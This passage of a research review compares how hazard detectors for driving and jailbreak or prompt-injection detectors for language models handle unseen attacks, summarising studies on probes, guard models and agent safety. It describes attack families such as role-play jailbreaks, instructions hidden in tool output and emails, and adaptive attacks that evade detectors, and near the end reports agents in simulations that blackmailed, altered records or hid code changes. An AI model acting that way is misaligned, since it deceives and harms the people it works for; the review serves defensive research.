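*COOOL* (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 dashcam videos to test how well systems handle "out-of-label" hazards, meaning those outside the categories labeled in driving datasets. The videos include kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke, as well as ordinary hazards such as cars and pedestrians. Entrants in the accompanying competition had to detect when the driver starts reacting, pick out the hazardous objects, and name them. The overall score is the average accuracy on these three tasks.

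Entrants received no labelled examples, but they received a box around every object that might be a hazard. The benchmark therefore does not test whether a system can detect that an object is there, which is the step at which the *CODA* detectors failed. To discourage guessing, the scoring divides the number of correct picks by the number of true hazards or the number of picks, whichever is larger. An entry that flags four objects when only one is hazardous scores at most 0.25 for that frame.

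*Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving* (Picek, Čermák and Hanzl, 2024) describes the entry that came second among 32 teams. "Zero-shot" means without training on examples of the task. The team tried several simple rules for picking out hazards and got these results on the 92% of the data used for the final ranking.

| Objects flagged as hazards | Score |
|---|---|
| The one nearest the centre of the image | 0.221 |
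| The three nearest the centre | 0.311 |
| All objects | 0.355 |
| All except cars | 0.474 |
| All except normal traffic | 0.535 |
| All except normal traffic and objects that barely move across the image | 0.570 |
| All that remain after filtering by a vision-language model | 0.568 |

Flagging only objects near the centre worked less well than flagging everything. The biggest gains came from discarding ordinary traffic, which the team identified using an image classifier with 100 everyday categories. The classifier often mislabelled objects. It labelled small, blurry vehicles as tanks or clouds, so the team counted both labels as normal traffic, and "shark" and "seal" were among its ten most common answers. These errors need not matter, since a wild boar labelled "shark" still doesn't count as normal traffic. The vision-language model filtered no better than this classifier combined with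 the movement rule.

These filters select objects that are unusual, whether or not they are dangerous. That works on COOOL because its creators chose videos with rare hazards, and every video contains at least one. On an ordinary road, the same filters would flag a harmless sofa on the pavement and miss a car pulling out.

The winning entry, which Duong and Gomez-Krämer (2025) describe in *Addressing Out-of-Label Hazard Detection in Dashcam Videos*, also relied on handwritten rules to choose the hazards. An object was more likely to be chosen if it

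- did not look like a common sight such as a car or traffic light;
- was near the centre of the image;
- moved in a different direction from the car;
- was inside a fixed zone that roughly matched the road;
- was small or appeared only briefly;
- appeared close to the moment when the driver reacted.

The last rule relies on a person's sense of danger, because a driver who brakes has already recognised the hazard. A driverless car has no driver's reaction to use as a clue.

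The winning entry used vision-language models only to name the objects it had already chosen. It scored 0.573 overall, against 0.518 for the runner-up and 0.256 for the organisers' baseline. The scores of its partial versions, together with Picek's score for never reporting a reaction, imply about 0.83 for detecting the reaction, 0.59 for choosing the hazard and 0.30 for naming it. It scored 0.785 overall on the 8% of the data for which entrants could check their scores during the competition. However, that sample is only about 16 videos, and the team had tuned its captions to the scoring method, which searched the first 35 characters for the right word. *Open-World Hazard Detection and Captioning for Autonomous Driving*, the fourth-placed entry, also used a vision-language model only for captions. It found the hazards using estimates of depth and road area.

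The second edition, in October 2025, had about 700 videos from COOOL and two other dashcam collections. Entrants had to estimate the time until the hazard, decide whether a clip showed a hazard, an accident or neither, identify the type of hazard, say who was involved and rate the severity of any crash. A vision-language model then turned the answers into a written report. The clips without incidents make this edition a better test of false alarms. But the organisers planned to supply annotated training videos, so some of the test hazards may just be new examples of types seen in training.

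### Asking a model whether a scene is dangerous

Shriram, Perisetla and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection*, relied more on vision-language models. One model described the hazards in frames from each COOOL video, and another listed the objects on the road. A language model then compared the two and picked out the anomalies. The team scored how closely the descriptions matched the meaning of human ones, where 1 was a perfect match and 0.80 was the threshold for success. The average score was 0.39. The system missed small hazards and produced no answer for some videos, which lowered the average.

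The prompts also reintroduced a list of hazards. In the first, a hazard could be "an animal, person, debris or anything that is blocking the road". In the last, the model had to look for anomalies "such as animals, birds, pedestrians and debris". The model might identify a flooded road as a hazard at the first prompt but leave it out at the last.

*Vision and Language* (2026) describes a simpler design that scores the whole scene without finding individual objects. It uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches text. The system compares each frame with seven hazard categories and with a general "hazard" prompt intended to catch anything the categories leave out.

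Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, tested how stable CLIP's verdicts are, using this formula:

hazard score = best match with a hazardous description − best match with a safe description

A positive score means "hazardous". If the two best matches were 0.27 and 0.25 (invented numbers), the score would be 0.02, and a small change in the image could reverse the verdict. Richards degraded 2,000 road images in seven ways, and on average 14.4% of the verdicts changed. Motion blur changed 24.2%, mostly from hazardous to safe. Covering part of the image changed 17.8%, mostly from safe to hazardous. Some of the degradations were severe, with up to 60% of the image covered. The test compares CLIP's verdicts on the degraded images with its verdicts on the clean ones, so it measures consistency, not accuracy. None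 of the six hazardous descriptions mentions water, so an empty flooded road might match "a clear road with no obstacles" better than any of them.

Richards also cites earlier evidence that vision-language hazard detectors overreact to ambiguous scenes. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) found a high rate of such false alarms. They tested Cosmos-Reason1, a model that Nvidia adapted for robotics, on practice clips for the hazard perception part of the British driving test. The model received five frames from each five-second window and had to answer "Anomaly", "Normal" or "Unknown". The team also tried compressing the model by storing its weights with fewer bits.

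| Bits per weight | Hazardous windows flagged | Normal windows flagged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 51 of 66 (77.3%) | 84 of 180 (46.7%) | 0.49 seconds |
| 8 | 50 of 66 (75.8%) | 81 of 180 (45.0%) | 0.79 seconds |
| 4 | 7 of 66 (10.6%) | 18 of 180 (10.0%) | 0.44 seconds |

The 4-bit version flagged hazardous and normal windows at almost the same rate, so its alarms carried almost no information. Runwal and colleagues aimed to catch at least 90% of hazards, with at least 80% of alarms correct. On video, the 16-bit version caught 77% of hazards, and only 38% of its alarms were correct.

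The model took about 25 seconds per frame before the team optimised it, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost 350 metres in that time. Optimisation cut the delay to half a second, in which the car travels 7 metres. The team measured both delays on a powerful desktop graphics card and had not yet tested the model in a vehicle. They intend it to run alongside the main driving software, which would still handle anything that needs a faster response.

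The wording of the prompt mattered too. In a separate test on still images of damaged roads, the 4-bit version found 47% of the damage with a long prompt that listed types such as potholes and cracks, but only 5.7% with a shorter one. The long prompt also specified the format of the answer, so the list may not account for the whole difference.

A vision-language model can't apply its visual knowledge if it doesn't receive the image. In *Unseen Hazard Recognition in Autonomous Driving Using Vision–Language and Sensor-Based Temporal Models* (2026), GPT-4o receives only the lane positions and the output of a conventional object detector, so if the detector misses a mattress, GPT-4o can't describe it.

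Other hazards are hard to spot because they are barely visible. In *UniDrive*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that models working from single frames or low-resolution images often miss small or distant hazards. Their model combines a sequence of low-resolution frames, which show movement, with a high-resolution version of the latest frame. They report better detection of small objects and good results on two driving datasets that were new to the model. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) tested several models on road scenes in Bangladesh and found all of them weak at anticipating latent hazards, which have not yet fully emerged, such as a child who might step out from behind a bus.

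Many of these tests used models small enough to run on a single graphics card. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable and might do better, but running one in a car and getting answers within half a second would be harder.

### Naming an object and judging its threat

A model can name an object correctly and still misjudge its danger. *Attention to Threat-Relevant Objects* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models find objects and rate their threat, instead of sorting them by class. Five experienced drivers rated objects in 936 images of unusual road scenes from 0 (minor threat) to 3 (high threat). The table shows how much the models' ratings differed from the drivers' on average, and how much the drivers' ratings differed from each other's.

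| | All objects | High-threat objects |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers compared with each other | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, finding and rating objects itself | 1.10 | 1.95 |
| ThreatReasoner, a related model with extra training | 0.78 | 1.18 |
| InternVL3, with a separate object detector | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| InternVL3, with added scene and depth information | 0.69 | 0.95 |

Qwen2.5-VL's error of 1.95 means that, on average, it rated high threats as roughly low ones. It also made the opposite mistake when it correctly identified a crane but rated it a high threat. The danger depended on the crane's location. It stood off the main road, and the drivers considered it a minor or low threat.

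Web captions seldom specify where an object is relative to the car. "A traffic cone" could describe a cone just ahead of the car or one on the far pavement. ThreatReasoner tended to give the same reasoning for every object of the same class until its training discouraged repetition. Afterwards, it could rate a distant cone as less threatening than a near one. Supplying InternVL3 with each object's class, position and estimated depth also reduced its average error, although its ratings of high-threat objects got slightly worse.

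These ratings are a limited measure of danger because a still image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, and the ratings reflect drivers' opinions rather than crash records.

ThreatReasoner's extra training used 1,000 images without threat labels. It rewarded the model for using the right format, not repeating itself and listing a reasonable number of objects. None of these rewards indicates which objects are dangerous, yet the average error fell from 0.95 to 0.78. The model had apparently already learned something about danger that its earlier answers did not fully reflect.

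### Transfer or a larger training set?

The model may have gained that knowledge from examples of the same hazards in its earlier training data. If so, the web served as a much larger scenario library, and the model needs to transfer only to new instances or sources. Or the model may have combined facts it learned separately, which would be transfer to a new type of hazard or even a new mechanism.

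COOOL provides little evidence of the second kind. Photographs of kangaroos and wild boars are common online. The videos may be online too, since many had watermarks before Shriram's team removed them. Simple filters for unusual objects chose the hazards as well as a vision-language model did.

A larger library is still useful to a carmaker. But if the models only recognise hazards that the web already covers, they will fail on those that rarely appear there, and the carmaker will again have to estimate what is missing from a list, though a larger one.

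The most direct test would be to hold out one type of hazard from the web data. Researchers would remove different material about floods from several copies of the data, train a model from scratch on each copy, and then show the models flooded roads.

| What remains in the training data | What a warning about a flooded road would suggest |
|---|---|
| Everything, including cars stranded in floods | The model may be recognising a familiar hazard |
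| Floods and engines, but nothing about vehicles in water | The model has combined facts it learned separately |
| Nothing about floods or about water damaging engines | The model is probably reacting to unfamiliarity alone |

The test would also need harmless scenes, such as shallow puddles and odd reflections, to show whether the model warns about anything strange. Training several large models would be expensive, and a smaller, cheaper model might fail because it is less able to combine facts. Filtering the training data is also difficult, because a single overlooked video of a stranded car could show the model the hazard it is being tested on.

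A cheaper test would insert computer-generated objects of invented shapes into real driving scenes, as Theodoridis and colleagues did with pedestrians and cars. Each object would appear once in the car's path and once beside the road. A model that warned only when the object was in the car's path would be judging the danger of something it could not have seen before. This would test new types of hazard but not new ways of causing harm, because the danger would still be a collision.

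## Do jailbreak detectors catch kinds of attack they were not trained on?

A jailbreak usually puts a new disguise on an old harmful aim. The aim may be a request for help with a crime, which every detector's training data includes, while the disguise may be one that nobody has used before. Such an attack is a new type of hazard but not a new mechanism. (New harmful aims are a separate problem.)

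Jailbreak detectors catch almost all attacks of kinds they were not trained on in some experiments, and almost none in others. Most of the difference comes from what the experimenters left in the training data, which harmless prompts they used for comparison, and how they set the threshold.

### Holding out one strategy

Hawkins and colleagues got some of the best results. Their detector, built on a small language model called BERT, missed 4% of role-play prompts when the training data contained none. For three strategies that involve claiming special privileges, it missed 0%, 0% and 4%. It did worst on appeals to ethics, where it missed 8%, as mentioned earlier.

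The ethics figure rests on weak data. People had labelled only ten prompts as appeals to ethics, compared with between 22 and 112 for each of the other four categories. The reported miss rate isn't a multiple of 10%, as it would be if the test had used only those ten prompts, so the test must also have included prompts that a classifier had assigned to the category, or reworded copies. The team made such copies by translating prompts into Spanish and back and by swapping in synonyms.

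The strategies also come mostly from one collection, which supplied the ordinary prompts and 1,405 of the 1,483 original jailbreaks. Its jailbreaks have a recognisable vocabulary, with frequent mentions of OpenAI, ethics and guidelines. On known strategies, a classifier that used only word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.986 and missed 4.2% of jailbreaks. Even a detector that had learned nothing about persuasion could fairly easily catch a held-out strategy written in the same vocabulary.

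### Holding out one dataset

Fomin withheld whole datasets, which also removes shared vocabulary and formatting. The drop in AUROC from 0.996 to 0.912, described earlier, was for a probe on Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. The same experiment on three other models gave drops of 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B. All four probes had scored above 0.99 with random splits, so the usual test did not show that two of them would transfer much worse than the others.

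The averages also hide large differences between datasets. The table shows the share of attacks caught, at a threshold of 0.5, in each of six attack-only datasets when that dataset was left out of training. It covers two sizes of Llama model.

| Withheld dataset | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Llama, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in the output of software tools | 98.9% | 64.8% |
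| Plain harmful requests (AdvBench) | 90.8% | 98.5% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 79.4% | 94.6% |
| Instructions hidden in emails | 71.4% | 61.5% |
| Jailbreaks in several languages | 55.8% | 77.5% |
| Harmful requests, some with added context (HarmBench) | 42.8% | 51.7% |

AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the smaller model's probe caught more than twice as many in one as in the other. A good result on one model also doesn't necessarily carry over to another. The probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the instructions hidden in tool output, although that dataset was the easiest for the probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

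When Fomin withheld whole categories of attack from training, accuracy fell sharply for plain harmful requests but only slightly for jailbreaks and hidden instructions. For hidden instructions, it fell from 62.3% to 61.6% when all three datasets of that kind were withheld. This looks like transfer to a new mechanism, since the victim of a hidden instruction is the user. But the probe was wrong in almost four cases out of ten either way, and some of the mixed datasets still in training contain attempts to hijack a model's instructions. For one of the three datasets, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the other two were removed from training, so related examples can mislead a probe.

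### Features that identify the dataset

To find out what the probes had learned, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as role play. Fomin trained a probe on these features, then retrained it without each dataset in turn and compared the weights:

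retention of a feature = the smallest value, across all datasets, of (weight without that dataset ÷ weight with every dataset)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 when every dataset is present. Its weight is 1.9 without the first dataset, 2.1 without the second and 0.06 without the third. Dividing each of these by 2.0 gives 0.95, 1.05 and 0.03, so the feature's retention is 0.03. Nearly all its apparent value came from the third dataset.

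Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this measure, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, rising from 14% to 56% on Llama as the cut-off goes from 0.3 to 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active much more often on malicious prompts than on benign ones, so a simple check of how well each feature separates the two classes would not have identified them as shortcuts.

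A feature with low retention may still be related to danger. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a genuine warning sign of that attack will lose its weight when that dataset is removed. Password extraction appears only in the password dataset, which accounted for more of the low-retention features than any other.

The probes could have used a prompt's source dataset as a shortcut. A classifier trained to identify that dataset was right 96.6% of the time using the autoencoder's features and 89.1% of the time using the original activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Fomin then tried seven ways of making the probes rely less on this information.

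| Remedy | Change in performance on withheld datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Training a network so that a second classifier cannot tell the datasets apart | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting each prompt by the inverse of its dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the inverse square root of the size | −0.5 |
| Giving each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
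| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 |
| Deleting the 22 shortcut features (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of these remedies comes close to closing a gap of 8 points or more. In the second, removing the 16 directions raised accuracy on the emails by 21.4 points but lowered it on the tool outputs by 34.4, while removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The directions that identify a dataset therefore also carry some information about danger, and deleting them discards both kinds of information.

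Deleting the 14 Llama shortcuts changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features took their place, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

### Wording instead of harm

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested more directly whether probes respond to harm or to phrasing. They trained each probe on one malicious dataset and one benign dataset, Alpaca, which contains everyday instructions, then tested it on HarmBench, AdvBench and Dolly, another set of everyday instructions.

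| Model and malicious training set | Accuracy on new prompts from the training datasets | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B, BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

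Both Gemma probes flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts, so lowering the threshold would not fix the probes. The HarmBench prompts were undisguised harmful requests from a new source.

Two further experiments suggest that wording is the cause. The team had a language model replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent, keeping the grammar and length the same. Probes that had been almost perfect on the originals classified only 8% to 37% of these rewritten requests as harmless. When the team rephrased the same innocent requests in a different style, the probes classified 83% to 100% as harmless. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

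A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the same datasets, so the wording alone was enough to separate the classes. This is the problem of two cues that always agree, in this case style and harm. The experiments show that probes will learn style when the data allow it. A model's activations may still contain usable information about harm, as several detectors trained without any jailbreaks suggest.

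### Training without any jailbreaks

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, used only safe prompts and plain harmful requests for training, each paired with a matching image. Their detector works in three steps:

1. A separate probe at each layer of the vision-language model estimates how likely the input is to be unsafe. Each probe learns from 100 safe and 100 unsafe examples.
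2. A small network, trained only on safe inputs, learns to compress the list of estimates and reconstruct it.
3. If the reconstruction error for a new input is large, the pattern of estimates is unlike that of safe inputs, and the detector flags it.

The idea is that a jailbreak changes the model's final answer but leaves traces of the harmful request in earlier layers. The team tested the detector on six kinds of attack that were not in its training data.

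| Model | Average AUROC | AUROC on the hardest attack | Attacks caught on average, with 1% false alarms | Hardest attack caught, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.982 | 0.965 | 48.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.984 | 0.925 | 76.4% | 0% |
| CogVLM | 0.971 | 0.880 | 71.7% | 0% |

The detector had an AUROC of 0.965 and a miss rate of 100% for the same attack on the same model. The team also reports results at a looser threshold, meant to allow about 10% false alarms, and these imply that the detector caught over 90% of the attack's examples on LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL. Most of those examples must therefore score higher than about 90% of safe inputs but lower than the top 1%. Whether the detector transfers to this attack depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept.

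Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, track how close a new prompt is to stored harmless and harmful prompts at each layer. They store the activations of 800 harmless and 800 plainly harmful prompts. At each layer, they rank all 1,600 by distance from the new prompt and average the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. Harmless prompts usually stay near other harmless prompts in every layer, while jailbreaks tend to be near harmful prompts in some layers and move towards harmless ones in later layers. An anomaly detector trained on the sequences of average ranks from harmless prompts flags any prompt whose sequence is unusual.

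Across ten kinds of attack, the detector's average AUROC was between 0.923 and 0.953 on four language models, and its worst single result was 0.835. Seven other detectors were much less consistent. One, which examines the model's gradients, scored 0.979 on one combination of attack and model and 0.012 on another. A score that far below 0.5 means it ranked nearly every attack as safer than the harmless prompts.

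*AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts some of a model's internal components so that the model rejects attacks. When trained only on plain harmful requests, the defence rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding two families of jailbreak to the training data raised this to 96.6%. Both versions also refused about 10% of prompts in a test for wrongly rejecting harmless requests. The jailbreak examples made almost no difference, which suggests that the defence had learned to respond to the harmful request within a jailbreak. But a high average can hide an attack that always succeeds, as the results from Liang and colleagues show.

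### Guard models in use

Many companies screen prompts with a guard model, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Fomin compared several published detectors on different families of attack. The probe in the table was not trained on any examples from the dataset it was tested on. Its threshold is 0.9, which gives it a false alarm rate close to Llama Guard's.

| Share flagged | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | ProtectAI v2 | Deepset v2 | Fomin's probe |
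|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 73.6% | 96.6% | 59.5% |
| Hidden instructions | 37.3% | 27.4% | 8.0% | over 99.9% | 53.1% |
| Extraction of secrets | 100.0% | 15.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 68.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.2% | 82.4% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard, which Meta designed to recognise harmful content in conversations, caught almost every plainly worded harmful request but fewer than a third of the jailbreaks. ProtectAI's detector did better on jailbreaks than on plain requests, because its developers trained it on prompt injections. Deepset's detector caught nearly all of both, but only by flagging most harmless prompts too. An overall score for any of these detectors would depend mostly on the mix of attacks in the test.

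Outsiders seldom know which attacks were in a guard model's training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a comparison of fifteen guard models by the developers of one of them, reports an overlap with training data of at least 27.1% for one test set and 21.3% for another. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried to avoid this problem by writing 145 new prompts, many of which present a harmful request as research or business. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall of the ten guard models tested, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on 1,300 public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

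That comparison exaggerates the drop, because 600 of the public prompts are harmless but only ten of the new ones are. A model that labeled everything safe would score 46% on the first set and 7% on the second. Still, most of the drop is real, because to get its scores Qwen3Guard must have caught at least 83% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones. Public prompts in the training data may explain some of the drop. The new prompts are probably also subtler, and they include borderline cases where a company's policy might differ from Young's labels. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, but it sometimes wrote the harmful content instead of giving a verdict.

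Other comparisons also find that a guard model's score depends on the attack used to measure it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one family of automated attack got past a guard model in 3% of attempts and another in 19%, although the second was allowed a median of 24 tries per forbidden task, against 720 for the first. *TRACE* (2026) reports that none of 18 guard models defended effectively against requests written in code, and that two of them detected nothing unsafe in the reasoning a language model wrote in response.

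Detectors can also fail when inputs change in length. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probes performed poorly on much longer inputs. New designs solved that problem, but the probes generalised broadly only when the team also trained them on varied data. Google now uses probes informed by this work in Gemini.

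### Why the results disagree

The table compares the main experiments by the three choices that seem to matter most.

| Study | Withheld from training | Safe cases in the test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | One of five strategies | Ordinary prompts, largely from the same collection | Miss rate at a fixed threshold | 0% to 8% |
| *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* | One of four attack families | Prompts set aside from the benign collection used in training | Miss rate at a fixed threshold | 0% to 0.1% |
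| Fomin | One dataset | Prompts from withheld datasets | Miss rate at 0.5, for datasets containing only attacks | 1% to 57% |
| Wang and colleagues | All but one malicious dataset | A different benign dataset | Miss rate at a fixed threshold | 57% to 100% |
| *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* | One of ten attack methods | Jailbreak attempts that failed | Accuracy | Usually under 70% |
| Liang and colleagues | All jailbreaks | A different set of image questions | AUROC | 0.97 to 0.98 |
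| Zhang and colleagues | All jailbreaks | Real users' prompts and harmless ones that sound alarming | AUROC | 0.92 to 0.95 |

A detector tested on a withheld dataset may still have trained on similar prompts. Fomin and Wang et al. both tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B with AdvBench withheld from training. Fomin's probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench, and Wang et al.'s probes caught 15.2% or 41.7%. Fomin's had trained on 16 other datasets, including HarmBench, whose prompts are similar to AdvBench's, while each of Wang et al.'s had trained on only one malicious dataset. The classifiers also differ slightly, but the breadth of the training data more likely explains the gap.

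**What counted as safe.** The leakage detector raised no false alarms, but the benign prompts in its test were new prompts from a familiar source, so the result is little evidence of how often it would raise false alarms with other users. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, every prompt contained a harmful request, and the probes predicted which prompts would succeed against a particular model, so the same prompt could count as "safe" for one model and dangerous for another. Different attacks apparently succeed for different reasons, so the probes' poor transfer doesn't mean that a detector would fail to recognise the harmful request the attacks share.

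Harmless prompts that sound dangerous are the hardest safe prompts to classify. Zhang and colleagues set every detector's threshold so that it flagged about 5% of ordinary prompts, then tested it on these harder ones. Their own detector flagged 2% of them, while one that uses a second language model as a judge flagged 55%. However, their detector's stored examples included 200 prompts from the same benchmark, so it was tested on new instances of a kind it had already seen. Adding such prompts to the judge's training data cut its false alarm rate to 26%.

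The strongest claims of transfer rely on AUROC, which requires no threshold, but an operator has to choose one before the new attack arrives. Liang's team set its thresholds using about 100 safe examples from the same dataset as the safe test cases. An operator could do the same only by sampling its own traffic. Fomin found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, depending on which dataset was withheld. An operator who used 0.5 for every dataset would lose little performance on some and a lot on others, without knowing which.

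None of these experiments used attacks tailored to the detector. Zhang and colleagues found that attackers who know a detector and adapt their prompts to it can reduce its catch rate to almost zero.

### Noticing that a new attack has arrived

A detector that misses a new attack might still be able to signal that something has changed. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) look for this change across a stream of prompts, because a single odd prompt could occur by chance. For each known attack method, they calculate how unusual each incoming prompt would be if that method had produced it, then average the results over the last ten prompts. If even the best-fitting method fits poorly three times in a row, the system raises an alarm and sends every later prompt for stricter review.

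The system uses the best fit among the known methods so that an attacker who switches between two of them does not set off the alarm. If a bad fit to any one method were enough, the alarm would go off on almost every stream, because a prompt from one method rarely resembles prompts from the others.

The system detected 45.8% of unseen attack methods. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%, but an earlier attack can affect its results for longer. Either version, when added to the detector from Zhang's team or to Prompt Guard 2, flagged a further 7 to 10 percentage points of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded. Developers could also use an alarm as a signal to collect new examples and retrain.

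The method assumes that the stream consists of attacks. An ordinary user's prompts would presumably fit none of the known attack methods either, so an operator would first need some other reason to suspect the user. The method also needs about a dozen prompts from the same new source before older prompts stop influencing the result, and an attacker whose first attempt succeeds will not send that many.

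## Does training against some harms carry over to other harms?

A company that trains a chatbot to refuse harmful requests might include examples of malware, fraud and hate speech but leave out a harm that becomes common a year later. A familiar harm can also appear in a new setting, as when a user asks an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) to commit fraud instead of explaining it. Either request could get past the model's training even if the user states it openly.

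Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave a reason to expect safety training to fail in some situations. A language model first learns from a very wide range of text, in a stage called pretraining, and later from a much smaller set of examples of safe behaviour. Its abilities can therefore extend to situations that its safety training doesn't reach, a problem they called mismatched generalisation. For instance, a model whose safety examples were all in English might refuse a request in English but answer it in another language it learned in pretraining. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses the same idea to explain why models that resist several attack techniques separately can fail when an attacker combines them.

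Both papers are mainly about new disguises. Experiments with new harms have had mixed results, from wide transfer to almost none.

### Leaving harm categories out of training

In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) tested whether a small guard model could detect types of harm left out of its training. They used WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labelled safe or unsafe, with each unsafe prompt also assigned one of 16 risk topics. They removed all training examples of four randomly chosen topics and compared the resulting guard with one trained on everything.

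They report F1, a score that combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe. Only unsafe prompts have a topic, so a guard presumably can't raise a false alarm within a topic. If so, F1 = 2c / (1 + c), where c is the share of unsafe prompts caught. The values of c in the table are calculated from F1 with this formula.

| Topic | F1, trained on all topics | F1, topic removed | Implied share caught, all topics | Implied share caught, topic removed |
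|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 97% | 100% |
| False information and disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98% | 98% |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 82% | 80% |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 77% | 45% |

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the guard learned general signs of unsafe behaviour instead of memorising each topic's vocabulary. The similarity between topics could also explain the pattern. The training data still included a separate topic on causing material harm through misinformation, so the guard had already been trained on material similar to disinformation. It also included cyberattacks, which have something in common with fraud. None of the remaining topics seems close to copyright. Copyright infringement is arguably a new mechanism of harm, since the victim is the owner of a text or a song, and a request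 for the full text of a novel contains no alarming words.

A guard that flagged every prompt would also score 100 on this measure, so the test doesn't show whether removing the topics led to more false alarms. The guard tested is tiny by current standards, and a larger model might have learned enough about copyright in pretraining to do better.

Running the same test on a leading chatbot would require its developer to remove a category and repeat the safety training. Outsiders can more easily compare how finished models handle different harms. In *aiXamine* (2026), the gap between a model's best and worst category averaged 16.8 points in ordinary safety tests and 47.0 points in tests of different styles of jailbreak. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that the performance of guard models varies greatly across risk categories, and suggests that developers underrepresented some risks. Weak results on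 those risks would then be a failure of transfer, but some categories may simply be harder to judge.

### From chat to agents

*AgentHarm* (2024) compares how often models refuse similar harmful tasks in a chat and as agents with tools. When the researchers added the same jailbreak text to both, GPT-4o refused 31.8% of the chat requests but only 9.1% of the agent tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 72.7% of the chat requests and 29.5% of the agent tasks. Without the jailbreak, refusals were also more common in chat. This is probably because refusal training had concentrated on chat. Both models have long been superseded, so the size of the gap may have changed.

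Moving to agents also changes how the harm happens. A person has to carry out a fraud that a chatbot describes, but an agent can send the messages itself. It can also do harm that nobody requested. Anthropic researchers found that leading models would resort to blackmail in some simulated workplaces, and the company has since reported substantial progress on those tests. But better behaviour in the known scenarios did not guarantee better behaviour in others. A broader search of simulated settings still found agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

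Guard models face a related problem, because the same unsafe case can reach them as a prompt, a reply or a long log of an agent's actions. *UniGuard* (2026) tests whether a guard treats these as versions of one case. The researchers found the stored examples closest to one version in the guard's internal representation and checked whether any came from the same case. A conventional guard could classify prompts and replies, but it did not place different versions of a case close together. Training a guard to do so reportedly improved its results on kinds of agent logs it had not trained on.

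Large models may need fewer examples. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model that monitored agents did almost as well on a category of misbehaviour after the researchers removed that category's examples from its prompt. It had probably learned about such misbehaviour in pretraining, so this is weaker evidence of transfer than a test on a type of harm excluded from training.

### What different harms share inside a model

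Transfer between harms would be easier to explain if a model handled them all with the same internal machinery. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for such machinery by deleting some of a model's weights. They first collected harmful answers from jailbroken models and gave each weight a score:

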